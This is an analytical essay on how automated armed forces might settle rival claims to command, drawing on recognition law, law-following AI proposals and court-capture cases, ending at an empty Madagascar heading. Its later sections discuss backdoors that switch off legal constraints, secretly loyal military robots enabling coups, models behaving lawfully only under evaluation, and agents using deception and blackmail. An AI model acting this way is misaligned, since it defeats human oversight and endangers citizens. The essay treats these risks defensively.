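Governments have mostly judged claimants by effective control, treating whoever actually governs the territory as the government. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), the British foreign secretary told the House of Commons in 1951 that a new regime qualified for provisional recognition once it controlled most of the territory and seemed likely to keep it. It qualified for full recognition once it was firmly established, whether or not Britain approved of it. In 1980 Britain stopped formally recognising governments, apart from occasional exceptions, but continued to use effective control as a guide to which regimes to deal with.

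The rival standard is legitimate origin, under which the government is whoever took office lawfully, even if they have since lost control. *Who is a legitimate government in exile?* (Talmon, 1999) lists exiled governments that other states recognised, including those of Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti and Ahmad Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone, elected presidents whom soldiers overthrew in the 1990s.

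Roth (2011), in *Secessions, Coups and the International Rule of Law*, calls effective control "unappealing at its core" because it reduces the law to accepting the results of "trials by ordeal". Its merit is that it keeps outsiders from interfering in civil conflicts. In *A Response to Jean d’Aspremont* (2011), Roth accepts that coups against freely elected governments now meet with disapproval abroad. But according to *Introduction to the AJIL Unbound Symposium on Recognition of Governments*, he regards democratic legitimacy as only a modest qualification to effective control and thinks that departures from effective control tend to be ad hoc.

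Effective control can't settle a command dispute in a country with automated forces, because it depends mostly on whom the machines already obey. Schmitt's definition of the sovereign has the same problem. Asking foreign governments wouldn't help if they also judged by effective control, because they would be waiting to see what the machines did.

Legitimate origin avoids this circularity, but foreign governments don't always intend recognition as a judgement on a claimant's origin. *Recognition of Governments in International Law* (Talmon, 1998) distinguishes recognition as a willingness to enter into official relations from recognition as an opinion on a government's legal status. An automated force would need the legal opinion, but a government may recognise a claimant because it needs someone to negotiate with.

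### Whether the forces followed

| | Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | The Gambia, 2016–17 | Venezuela, from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant recognised over the incumbent | Alassane Ouattara | Adama Barrow | Juan Guaidó |
| Who recognised him | The UN, the African Union and the regional bloc ECOWAS | The UN, the African Union and ECOWAS | More than 50 states, but not Russia or China |
| How fast | The UN certified his win a day after the first result | The African Union set a date in advance | The United States the same day, Britain 12 days later |
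| What the forces did | Much of the army fought for the incumbent | The army chief changed sides once foreign troops had entered | The high command stayed with the incumbent |
| How long it took | About four months, with a war | Two days after the term ended | Almost four years, without success |

Before Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, the parties to its civil war had agreed to a UN role in the vote, and the Security Council had given the UN's envoy, Choi Young-jin, the task of certifying it. After the run-off on 28 November, the electoral commission declared that Ouattara had beaten the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, with 54% of the vote. The Constitutional Council, headed by an ally of Gbagbo, cancelled the results in seven northern departments and declared Gbagbo the winner. The electoral code allowed it to annul the election and order a new one, but not to change the winner.

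Choi had checked copies of the tally sheets. On 3 December he certified Ouattara's victory, adding that Ouattara would have won even if all of Gbagbo's complaints had been valid. Much of the army still stayed with Gbagbo. Former rebels fighting for Ouattara captured Gbagbo on 11 April 2011, after UN and French helicopters attacked his heavy weapons. About 3,000 people died in the crisis.

An automated force that took Choi's certificate as an input would have changed commanders on 3 December, and might have prevented the war. But it would also have overruled the body that had the final say on election results under the constitution. That body had clearly misused its power in this case, but a foreign envoy could also misuse the power to certify results.

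A struggle over money in Côte d'Ivoire shows how foreign recognition can fail to take effect. In late December, ministers from the region's monetary union told its central bank to accept only the signatures of Ouattara's officials. The bank's governor favoured Gbagbo and let Gbagbo keep drawing money until the region's other leaders forced the governor out in January. Gbagbo then seized the bank's branches in the country. A plotter could likewise ignore foreign recognition if he controlled the computers that were supposed to act on it.

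In The Gambia, Yahya Jammeh, president for 22 years, lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded, changed his mind a week later and petitioned the Supreme Court. The court had too few judges to hear the case, and the foreign judges it needed would not be available for months. The African Union announced that it would stop recognising Jammeh on 19 January 2017, when his term ended. On that day Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and Senegalese-led ECOWAS troops entered The Gambia. Jammeh agreed to step down two days later.

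The troops' legal authority depended on Barrow's consent. Drummond (2017), in the ILA Reporter article *Rival governments and the authority to represent the state*, notes that Barrow had never governed the country when he consented, and that the intervention would have been unlawful if he lacked authority to represent the state. She adds that nobody seriously argues that recognition is the legal test of that authority. Barrow had won the election, and the result was good for Gambians. But neighbouring governments had in effect chosen the president whose permission they needed to send in their troops.

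Foreign recognition alone has rarely changed whom an army obeys. In Honduras, the unrecognised government lasted seven months with the army's support. In the Gambia, the army chief gave way when a stronger army was crossing the border. If automated forces obeyed whichever government foreign states recognised, recognition could take effect without an invasion. That would save lives when foreign states were right, but it would also make their mistakes easier to impose.

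### The gold in London

The Bank of England holds gold for Venezuela's central bank, worth about $1.95 billion at the time of a 2021 court judgment. After Guaidó claimed the presidency, he and Maduro each had their own board at the central bank. Both boards sent instructions about the gold, and the Bank of England asked a court which board to follow.

Britain recognised Guaidó on 4 February 2019, as an exception to its 1980 policy. A minister justified this by saying that Guaidó and the National Assembly had acted consistently with the Venezuelan constitution. The Foreign Office was thus interpreting Venezuela's constitution, and it sided against Venezuela's highest court.

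Under the one-voice principle, English courts accept the government's formal statement about who heads a foreign state. In 2020 the Court of Appeal thought that Britain might still recognise Maduro as president in fact, because the government had kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges should not consider such conduct when the government's statement was clear. The government had named Guaidó, so Britain didn't recognise Maduro for any purpose.

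Automated forces would need to treat recognition just as strictly, relying on one signed statement from one named office rather than on guesses from a government's behaviour. The ruling still did not release the gold, because the courts had to deal with the Venezuelan judgments against Guaidó's board. Conventus Law notes that after Guaidó's interim presidency ended, Britain recognised neither him nor Maduro. The gold could stay in a vault until someone had clear authority over it, but a country can't leave its defences without a commander for years.

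### After the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas. That night Venezuela's top court ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over his powers (Buenos Aires Times, *Venezuela’s Supreme Court orders VP Delcy Rodríguez to temporarily take charge*, 2026). The defence minister endorsed the ruling on television the next day. By the end of the month the military had pledged loyalty to her and she had formally assumed command (MIA, *Rodríguez takes command of Venezuela's armed forces*, 2026).

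On 10 March, nine weeks after the Venezuelan forces accepted Rodríguez, the US government told a federal court in New York that it recognised her as the "sole Head of State", according to Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026). In September Britain said it would appoint an ambassador but that this did not endorse any political faction (The Straits Times' *Britain upgrades diplomatic relations with Venezuela*). In late October Rodríguez was still demanding that the Bank of England return the gold, according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026).

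American policy on Venezuela shows how much recognition depends on what the recognising government wants. The United States recognised Guaidó in 2019 and, after his interim presidency ended, the opposition legislature elected in 2015. Four months after the 2024 election, it called the opposition's candidate president-elect. It then recognised the vice-president of Maduro, whose government it had rejected throughout. It officially explained that recognising her would help bring about a transition to democracy, which doesn't establish that she held office lawfully. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela After Maduro* criticises the Venezuelan court for inventing a concept of "forced absence" instead of treating the presidency as permanently vacant, which would have meant an election.

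Recognition is also a dangerous test because one of the states that grants it may be the attacker. The United States had not recognised Maduro for almost seven years when it sent forces to capture him. If Venezuela's automated forces had obeyed only a commander recognised by the United States, they would not have defended Caracas on 3 January. A foreign government could also demand oil contracts or military bases before recognising a claimant, who would be under great pressure to agree if recognition also brought command of an army.

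### Rival delegations at the United Nations

The United Nations has a standing procedure for choosing between rival governments, but only to decide who represents a country at its meetings. Each year the General Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine member states, which normally include the United States, Russia and China. The committee examines the documents that authorise each delegation, and the Assembly makes the final decision. A 1950 resolution leaves members wide discretion, advising them to consider rival claims in light of the UN Charter's purposes and the circumstances of each case.

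*Role of the General Assembly in Determining the Legitimacy of Governments* describes the dispute over Myanmar. The army overthrew the civilian government in February 2021, and representatives of the elected legislators announced a National Unity Government in April. Myanmar's ambassador to the UN, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup. The junta dismissed him and proposed a replacement, but the National Unity Government backed him. In December 2021 the UN Credentials Committee postponed its decision on who would represent Myanmar, and it did so again in later sessions.

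Kyaw Moe Tun kept Myanmar's seat while the committee postponed its decision. This helped the overthrown government, which had appointed him before the coup. After a self-coup, the same default would keep the plotter's ambassador in place. The committee can act faster when the major powers agree. For example, the Assembly accepted Ouattara's ambassador within four weeks of the Ivorian run-off. In Myanmar, the army obeyed the junta regardless of who held the seat.

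### A regional body that can only confirm

A treaty could limit foreign governments' discretion over which claimant to recognise. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which the African Union adopted in 2007, treats an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election as an unconstitutional change of government. Countries accept such rules before they know which claimant they will favour, and ratifying them gives neighbours some legal standing to object.

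For automated forces, the treaty could let a regional body confirm a claim to command but never make one. A domestic authority, such as the electoral commission, would first have to declare a winner. The regional body would have a few days to confirm the declaration by a two-thirds vote. Its confirmation could be one part of a quorum rule, under which a claim counts only if several separate bodies support it. In The Gambia, the commission had declared Barrow the winner and the neighbouring governments agreed, so automated forces could have switched to him when Jammeh's term ended, without foreign troops.

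This also reduces the problem of friendly votes. ECOWAS had 15 members in 2017, so confirming Barrow would have taken ten votes, and six members could have blocked it. Jammeh's allies might have delayed Barrow, but they couldn't have made Jammeh the winner. In April 2019 the Organization of American States, which covers most of the Americas, accepted Guaidó's envoy with 18 votes from its 34 active members. A two-thirds rule would have blocked him, which seems right for a claim as doubtful as Guaidó's, though it could also block a sound one.

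Côte d'Ivoire is a harder case because two domestic bodies declared different winners. A regional body that confirmed either declaration would have decided the election, so the treaty or the national constitution would have to specify in advance whose declaration counts.

A plotter could also withdraw from the treaty. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rulers, left ECOWAS in January 2025, a year after announcing their withdrawal. A country could guard against this with a rule that its forces' software stays the same after it leaves the treaty until the next election has been held. The plotter would then have to change the software as well as leave the treaty.

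Even a body that can only confirm a commander would have some influence over another country's weapons. A country could limit that influence to changes of commander and, as with a court's suspensions, to operations at home. If the regional body missed its deadline, the domestic rule would apply. A small country that already relies on its neighbours might accept these terms, but the United States and China almost certainly wouldn't.

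## AI that judges command claims for itself

A court, legislature or foreign government has to communicate its decision to the armed forces, and a plotter can block the message. Automated forces could instead use the constitution, the election returns and both claimants' arguments to judge who the lawful commander is, and then obey that person. They could decide within seconds, and nobody could stop them by locking a building or denying a quorum, but their interpretation of the law would come from whoever trained them.

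### Loyal within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that helped their principal. A henchman resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only as a prediction of what will happen to him. A law-following agent would act as if it held what Hart called the internal point of view, treating a legal duty as a reason in itself.

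Earlier proposals would have had engineers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read statutes and judgments with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. A system with those skills could at least consider a claim to the presidency.

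They want the rule in government first because the threat of punishment works least well there. Officials often have legal immunity, and an AI agent doesn't fear prison. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which ruins his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, the state in the example is immune, and the medical staff thought the note was genuine.

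O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are firmest about the government's coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, law enforcement and imprisonment. They suggest that Congress fund AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. Their list omits fighting foreign enemies, but sending armed robots into a capital city is close enough to law enforcement to raise the same concerns.

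Refusing illegal orders settles only some command disputes. In her dissent in *Trump v. United States*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering Seal Team Six, an elite navy unit, to assassinate a rival. A law-following system could refuse that order without knowing who was president. But many orders in a command dispute, such as "guard the finance ministry", are lawful from the president and unlawful from someone whose term has just ended. To handle such an order, the system has to judge who commands, and so it decides the dispute itself.

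### Its own reading or a court's

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how a system should decide what the law requires. They worry that a system relying on its own reading might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and that acting on them could destabilise the legal order. In some cases the law may not contain an answer. They find it more intuitively appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule, because that ties its decisions to an institution people already accept.

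The two methods could have given different answers in Seoul in the hours between the National Assembly's vote to end martial law and President Yoon's announcement that it was over. A system that predicted court rulings might have relied heavily on the 1955 judgment that such a vote takes effect only when the president carries it out, and kept obeying Yoon's commanders until he did. A system using its own reading of the constitution might have withdrawn immediately. But the precedent may no longer apply, and such crises are too rare to provide many recent cases, so even a good forecaster would have been unsure.

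Designers would also have to decide what kind of judges the system should assume when it predicts a ruling. O'Keefe and his co-authors don't want it to count on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, even if these would change the result. They compare the system to an American federal judge applying state law on a point the state's courts haven't settled. The judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule, but can't base the prediction on one of its members being easy to bribe.

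Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, similarly suggests in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the system should predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Otherwise, if the judges joined a coup, the AI would join it too. His host objected that good faith is hard to define, and Davidson replied that AI systems can work with vague standards much as people do.

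An AI that forecasts how a court would settle a command dispute may reach a different answer if it assumes the judges act in good faith. In Moldova in June 2019, a forecast of the Constitutional Court's actual ruling would have favoured Filip, the sitting prime minister, and the court did side with him. A forecast that assumed good faith might well have favoured Sandu, because parliament had elected her within the three-month deadline, as usually counted in calendar months. A system that kept obeying Sandu after the ruling would be overruling real judges because it thought honest ones would have decided differently.

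If a real ruling always replaces the AI's forecast, the court remains the arbiter, and the forecast only settles command for the days or weeks before it rules. This seems a much safer job for the AI, but it still has some influence, because whoever the forecast favours commands the forces in the meantime, and judges who tend to side with the likely winner, as Helmke found in Argentina, may then rule as predicted. A cautious designer could let a claimant with a 60% chance of winning in court command the defence against foreign attack, but require a 95% chance before the forces obey his orders at home.

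### Questions that no court will take

O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. After *Nixon v. United States*, for example, American judges would probably decline to review the Senate's removal of a president, so the Senate's decision would stand. An AI system could therefore defer to whichever body the courts would leave the question to, even though predicting what the courts would do doesn't by itself identify a commander.

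Deferring to the body that the courts leave a question to works badly when that body is one of the claimants. If the courts left the existence of an emergency to the president, the system would have to accept his claim that there was one. It could instead predict how judges would rule if they had to, but it would have little to base the prediction on and would mostly be using its own reading of the law. A legislature could avoid this problem by specifying in a statute whose decision the forces should follow when the courts decline a case.

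The system might also have to accept the president's reading of the law. Attorney general opinions bind the executive branch, and an automated army is part of that branch. In a disputed count, the incumbent's lawyers could issue an opinion that the election was void. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether requiring government AI to reject some presidential interpretations would intrude on the president's authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not, but want them to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power.

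Their proposal to attach the requirement to funding probably gives Congress its strongest legal position, because Congress would be refusing to buy a kind of system, not giving command to someone else. The requirement could also be narrow. The system could accept the president's legal view on most military questions, as officers do, but ignore it on whether he still holds office and on the powers of the bodies that can remove or overrule him, because on those questions he would be judging his own case.

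### One judge and every machine

If automated forces follow court rulings, a single trial judge could change how all of them interpret the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this would put more pressure on judges and spread even an honest judge's unusual legal philosophy to every system. They propose that a panel of district judges, "randomly chosen from around the country", hear such disputes first, but they don't specify its size. They cite as precedent an American procedure that sends certain election cases to three-judge panels.

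A lottery helps against a few bad judges, as it does with an emergency panel drawn from a single court. If one judge in five would support the incumbent regardless of the law, such judges would be a majority on about 10% of three-judge panels and 2% of nine-judge panels.

If half the judges would support a claimant regardless of the merits, his chance of winning is 50% with a randomly selected panel of any odd size. Random selection therefore protects the forces from a rogue judge, but not from a judiciary that one party has filled over many years. The panel's ruling would also reach every machine at once. Requiring an appeal court to confirm a new interpretation before it takes effect would limit the damage from a mistake, though a claimant with a sound case would have to wait.

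### Do models judge the law steadily?

There is good evidence that AI systems have become better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal skills. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, but by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades. Newer models probably do better still.

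These scores don't show that a model would judge a command dispute consistently. An exam measures the quality of answers to many questions, but a model judging a disputed presidency must give the same answer to one question, even if someone rewords it or reorders the evidence. The workshop report treats robustness against "adversarial attacks and perturbations" as a separate measure from accuracy. It also warns that test questions can leak into training data, that law varies by country, and that judges often omit part of their real reasoning from published opinions. That omission is a particular problem for a system meant to predict judges' decisions.

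The report also describes a study that compared models with human jurors. When deciding whether someone had been negligent, both gave more weight to whether other people usually took a precaution than to its costs and benefits. This is mildly encouraging for using models to predict court decisions, because a good predictor has to reproduce human biases. But other replications found cases where models and people disagreed, sometimes depending on the model, and jurors deciding about negligence are quite unlike constitutional judges deciding who is president.

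Small error rates can do a lot of damage in an army. Suppose 1,000 automated units judge the dispute separately, each with a 95% chance of backing the lawful claimant. On average, 50 of them will obey the other claimant, and they may start shooting at the rest. If a single AI decides for all of them, the army stays united, but there is a 5% chance that all of it obeys the wrong person. Human officers also make mistakes, but they have different information and different friends, so they are less likely to all make the same one.

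Davidson suggests putting systems from two companies in each robot, so that one controls it and the other can shut it down. If each system backed the wrong claimant in 5% of disputes and their errors were independent, both would back the wrong claimant in 0.25% of disputes. In another 9.5% they would disagree, and the robot would stop. The real benefit would be smaller, because companies train their models on much of the same text and the errors would overlap.

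### Who chooses its legal philosophy

A textualist judge follows the ordinary meaning of a law's words, while a purposivist interprets them in light of the law's purpose. The workshop participants asked which approach a law-following AI should take, a choice that could decide a command dispute. In Venezuela in 2019, the constitution's list of grounds for a presidential vacancy did not include a fraudulent election, so a textualist system would probably have rejected Guaidó's claim. A purposivist system might have accepted it if it read the clause as meant to keep people without a valid mandate out of office.

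Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that training AI on either the letter or the spirit of the law causes problems. A system trained on the letter may find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the law's purpose. A system trained on the spirit has to infer that purpose, which takes moral and social judgment. Following the law was supposed to be easier to agree on than following values, but the need for such judgment brings back the disagreement about values.

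Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list several choices that somebody has to make for a law-following system, including how it interprets the law, which country's law applies, which areas of law it follows and how strong a guarantee of compliance it needs. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide jurisdiction, a question that arises when a command dispute involves a government in exile or a region trying to secede.

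Developers now make many of these choices in documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's "constitution" and OpenAI's "model spec". O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note that leading companies have begun instructing their systems to obey the law even when someone tells or pushes them not to. Kolt and colleagues object that the selection of principles is often opaque and gets too little public input. A general instruction to obey the law has the same gap as an instruction to respect the chain of command.

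In AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, the leading AI company has a vaguely worded specification for its AI that seems to put the company's own leaders at the top of the chain of command. Later, any change to the specification needs the approval of an oversight committee of technology executives and government officials, including the president. The scenario also describes how the chief executive could get around an AI's law-following if the specification told it to obey him. He could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and the AI might comply because doing so would probably be legal.

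Once the armed forces have bought a system, NSPM-11 bars the company from materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval, which shifts control over the system's approach to law towards the executive. A legislature could reduce both problems by writing the rules for command disputes itself. If a statute specified whether a certificate stays valid during an appeal, the system's general approach to law would matter much less.

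Even a well-trained system would lack the authority to judge who commands. In H. L. A. Hart's account of law, rules of adjudication empower particular people to settle disputes, and no country has empowered software to settle disputes over its presidency. Refusing an order requires much less authority, since a soldier can decline to commit a crime without being a judge. Choosing a commander binds everyone else, so a legislature would have to grant that power explicitly.

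Hernandez Delgado points to a possible model in British financial law. An authorised unit trust is an investment fund that isn't a legal person, but it can't operate until a regulator approves it. An AI system could likewise need approval before deployment and again after material changes to its capabilities or purpose. This would settle who allowed the system to judge command claims, but not who could correct it afterwards. Officials who could reverse its decision during the dispute would be the arbiter, and if nobody could, the system's decision would be final.

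### Forged facts and hidden loyalties

Unlike a court, which hears both sides, a system in the field receives arguments only from those who can reach it. A claimant who controlled the network could send his own arguments and block his opponent's. A claimant with a copy of the system could also privately test thousands of versions of his case on it and send the one that worked best. The AI 2027 scenario describes a head of state whose AI follows orders unless they are flagrantly illegal, so a plotter needs only an excuse that keeps a coup from looking flagrantly illegal.

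Designers could borrow from court procedure. Both claimants would file arguments of the same length, each would see and answer the other's, and every copy of the system would receive the same record. This would make manipulation harder, but the decision would take hours or days instead of seconds. The procedure also depends on a communication channel that neither claimant controls.

Forged evidence is harder to deal with, because a weapon can't visit a polling station to check a tally sheet. The system could accept only documents signed by named officials, such as the head of the electoral authority. But the more it relies on signatures, the less it judges for itself. If it accepts only the electoral authority's certificate, the authority decides the dispute and the system just checks that the certificate is genuine.

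A system with a hidden loyalty could ignore the evidence about who should command. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that a backdoor could let someone switch off a system's legal constraints with a secret phrase. Forethought describes military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Letting the system judge would make such tampering easier to hide. If a force is ordered to obey the certified winner, everyone can see that something is wrong when it obeys the loser, but if it is ordered to follow its best reading of the law, a disloyal choice can look like a defensible legal opinion.

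Hernandez Delgado warns that testing might not catch "performative compliance", in which a model behaves lawfully only while people are evaluating it. The evidence includes Anthropic experiments in which capable agents used deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. Hernandez Delgado wants tests of whether lawful behaviour breaks down when the context changes, along with monitoring after deployment. Davidson proposes having two companies' models audit each other for secret loyalties, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

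These checks are worth having, but a disputed presidency is especially hard to test for. It may happen once in the system's life or never, so testers have to simulate it. A model that can recognise a test might behave well in every simulation and still behave differently in a real dispute.

### Obey the best reading, or sit it out

AI 2027 briefly suggests two ways to train military AI for a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis. The systems could obey their best interpretation of the law, or they could stay out of the crisis by default and leave it to the human military. AI 2027 states that the ending containing this suggestion is not a recommendation.

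The two defaults differ when a count is disputed and the incumbent alleges fraud against a certified challenger. Systems that obey whoever they judge more likely to be the lawful president would weigh the certificate against the evidence of fraud. If that evidence is weak, they would obey the challenger immediately, and no soldier would have to guess what the others will do. But suppose the incumbent's security service has forged tally sheets and a friendly judge suspended the certificate that morning. The systems might then put the incumbent's chance of being the lawful president at 55%, and he would command the whole automated army because of a narrow legal judgment.

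If the systems obey neither claimant, the human soldiers decide the outcome, as they would have before automation. This limits what a forgery can achieve, but it only works if the human army is large enough to affect the outcome. Davidson points out that a plotter with only 10% of the forces secretly loyal to him could succeed if the other 90% defaulted to inaction. The loyal machines would take the key buildings before anyone opposed them.

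| In the disputed count | Systems obey their best reading | Systems sit it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fraud claim is plainly weak | The challenger commands at once | The same, if the systems don't treat the claim as real ambiguity |
| Forged returns make the claim look strong | The incumbent may get the whole automated force | Human soldiers decide |
| A tenth of the machines secretly obey the incumbent | The other nine-tenths can oppose them | Only human soldiers can oppose them |
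| A foreign state attacks the same day | One commander directs the defence | Nobody directs the machines, unless the rule exempts defence |

Machines that sit out disputes still need legal judgment, because they have to recognise when a crisis is genuinely ambiguous. A candidate who would lose on the best reading of the law and evidence therefore has a reason to create doubt so that the machines sit out. An incumbent could use a plausible lawsuit or forged election returns to turn a certain defeat into a contest among human soldiers, whose commanders he may have appointed.

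Davidson thinks that no default is neutral. If California tried to secede illegally with broad public support, he says, a fully automated military would already contain an implicit answer about whose side to take, whereas today a power struggle would settle the question. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that training systems on the law could make countries too stable, since it is probably good that parts of a state can sometimes break away illegally, as the American colonies did. Davidson conceded that this approach might lock in too much, though he hadn't thought much about how much good lawbreaking has done. He floated telling the systems to be wise in such crises and weigh what is best for the broad future. This would give them far more discretion than either default in AI 2027, and neither claimant could predict what they would do.

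A narrower version of sitting out seems better. The machines would not choose between the domestic claimants, but they would keep defending the country against foreign forces under the last undisputed orders. They would refuse anyone's orders to detain legislators or judges or to seize ballots, and would stop other machines from doing so. They would take domestic orders again once the human arbiter named in law had ruled.

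Guarding the ballots requires much less legal judgment from the machines than picking a president, and a small disloyal minority would no longer face an idle majority. A serious drawback is that the machines might have to use force against people sent by the real president, who could believe that he was rescuing the ballots from fraud. A legislature would have to authorise that in advance and set out how much force the machines could use.

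## Does naming an arbiter in advance direct plotters toward it?

Automated forces that wait for a human arbiter's ruling need a law that names the arbiter. Plotters can read that law to learn which few officials they have to control. One might conclude that a country should leave the arbiter unnamed, as many countries with human armies do.

### The argument

If the forces obey whoever body X certifies as commander, anyone who controls X controls the forces. X might be a court of nine judges or an electoral board of five, which would be easier to control than an army. A plotter will therefore target X, so naming it in advance makes the country easier to seize.

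The first step holds only for forces that obey every valid certificate. If a frightened court rules for a usurper, some human officers will accept the ruling and others won't, so he still has to win over troops. He doesn't have to do this when the forces are automated and obey the court's certificate.

Naming an arbiter makes a country easier to seize only if the plotter had no easier route already. One measure of difficulty is the number of people he must corrupt. To use invented figures, taking over a human army with no arbiter might require 200 officers, while taking over an automated army that obeys a nine-judge court would require only five judges. But an automated army with no named arbiter might obey anyone who holds a valid credential, and three people might control the credentials. Naming the court would then only add a harder route than the one he already had, and protecting the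 judges would not make the country safer unless the credentials were protected too.

Leaving the arbiter unnamed also favours insiders. Officials in the defence ministry would know which office the machines depended on, while the opposition, the courts and the press might not.

There are other replies to the objection that naming an arbiter directs plotters toward it. Where no ruling decides who commands, claimants compete for control of the troops, and many people sometimes die, as in Moscow in 1993. Capturing an institution usually takes longer than seizing a barracks and leaves a public trail of votes and appointments. A country can also guard nine judges more easily than it can watch every officer. These replies only partly answer the concerns raised by the record of three high courts.

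### Venezuela: taking over a court in stages

In early 2004 Venezuela's high court, the Supreme Tribunal, had 20 justices, whom lawyers there considered evenly split between allies and opponents of President Hugo Chávez. Each camp controlled some of the court's six chambers, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Courts*. In March the electoral chamber, where the opposition had a majority, restored 876,017 signatures to a petition for a referendum on removing Chávez. A week later the constitutional chamber, where his allies had a majority, ruled that it had jurisdiction and overturned the decision. Automated forces programmed to obey "the court" would have received contradictory rulings within eight days.

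In May, Chávez's supporters in the National Assembly enlarged the court to 32 seats. If a nominee failed three times to win two-thirds of the Assembly, a simple majority could appoint him on the fourth vote. Supporters said the court needed more justices to handle its workload, but several justices told Human Rights Watch that only two chambers had trouble keeping up. The law also let a simple majority "nullify" a justice's appointment, although the constitution required two-thirds to remove one. Within weeks the Assembly had removed one of the three justices behind the rulings that had most angered the government, and the other two had resigned when they risked indefinite suspension.

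The justice whom the Assembly removed, Franklin Arrieche, had written a 2002 ruling in favour of four generals accused of joining a coup. He had blocked an earlier attempt to remove him with an injunction from the court. This time the constitutional chamber rejected his appeal, and a few months later it revoked the 2002 ruling. The old court was hardly neutral either, since it had issued that ruling by a slim majority after recusing two justices who supported Chávez and seating substitutes.

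In October 2015 the court approved the early retirement of 13 more justices, two of whom later said that all 13 had acted under pressure. The opposition won the legislative election in December, and the outgoing Assembly chose 13 replacements by simple majority before the new members took their seats. *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán, 2017), a report for the International Commission of Jurists, describes how the court's suspension of the Amazonas members then cost the opposition its two-thirds majority, the share it needed to remove a justice. The report also describes two rulings in March 2017 that suspended the Assembly's constitutional powers.

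It is harder to free a court from capture than to capture it. Caracas Chronicles' *A Note on Supreme Tribunal Reform* (2016) points out that the constitutional chamber of Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal could strike down any law reforming the court. That chamber has twice decided who would exercise the presidency. According to I-CONnect, in January 2013 it let Vice-President Maduro act for Chávez, who was ill in Cuba, without declaring a vacancy, and in 2026 it did much the same for Delcy Rodríguez on its own initiative.

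Ten justices left Venezuela's Supreme Court in May 2026, four months after American forces captured Maduro. But the judge who had validated Maduro's disputed 2024 election victory still presided over the court, according to El País' *El Supremo de Venezuela se reorganiza con suplentes* (2026). In October the National Assembly swore in 12 members from outside parliament to the 23-member committee that screens candidates for all 32 seats on the court. Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección* reports that eight of the other 11 members are government allies.

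The capture of Venezuela's supreme court was slow and visible, as defenders of named arbiters would predict. Almost 13 years passed between the packing law and the rulings of 2017. But each step had a legal form and a stated reason, so at no point could everyone agree that the court had been captured.

### El Salvador: taking over a court in an evening

In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with armed soldiers to press for a security loan. The Supreme Court responded by barring the defence ministry from doing anything the constitution did not allow, which made the court an arbiter of disputed orders. Over the next year its five-member Constitutional Chamber ruled repeatedly that Bukele had exceeded his authority, according to WOLA (2021), a human rights group in Washington.

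Bukele's party then won control of the legislature, and the new members first met on 1 May 2021. Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* that 64 of the 84 members voted that day to replace all five judges. The judges ruled that the vote was unconstitutional. Webber (2021) reports in *In El Salvador, new legislative assembly dismisses all constitutional chamber judges* that the members then dismissed the attorney general, who had been investigating Bukele's ministers. Police escorted the new judges to their offices. In a statement published by OHCHR (2021), a UN expert on judicial independence said the Assembly had not followed the minimum guarantees of due process.

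A force programmed to obey the Constitutional Chamber would have faced two sets of judges that evening. The old judges had ruled that they were still in office, and the legislature had sworn in their replacements. Which set the force obeyed would have depended on who maintained its list of judges and how soon changes to that list took effect.

The new chamber ruled in September 2021 that a president could seek immediate re-election, and Bukele won a second term in 2024. The capture happened openly, but Bukele was very popular and few people tried to stop it on the night. It was also harder than the argument assumes. Bukele didn't have to corrupt five judges, but he had to win more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. A plotter without that support would have needed bribes or threats.

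### Madagascar: endorsement after the fact

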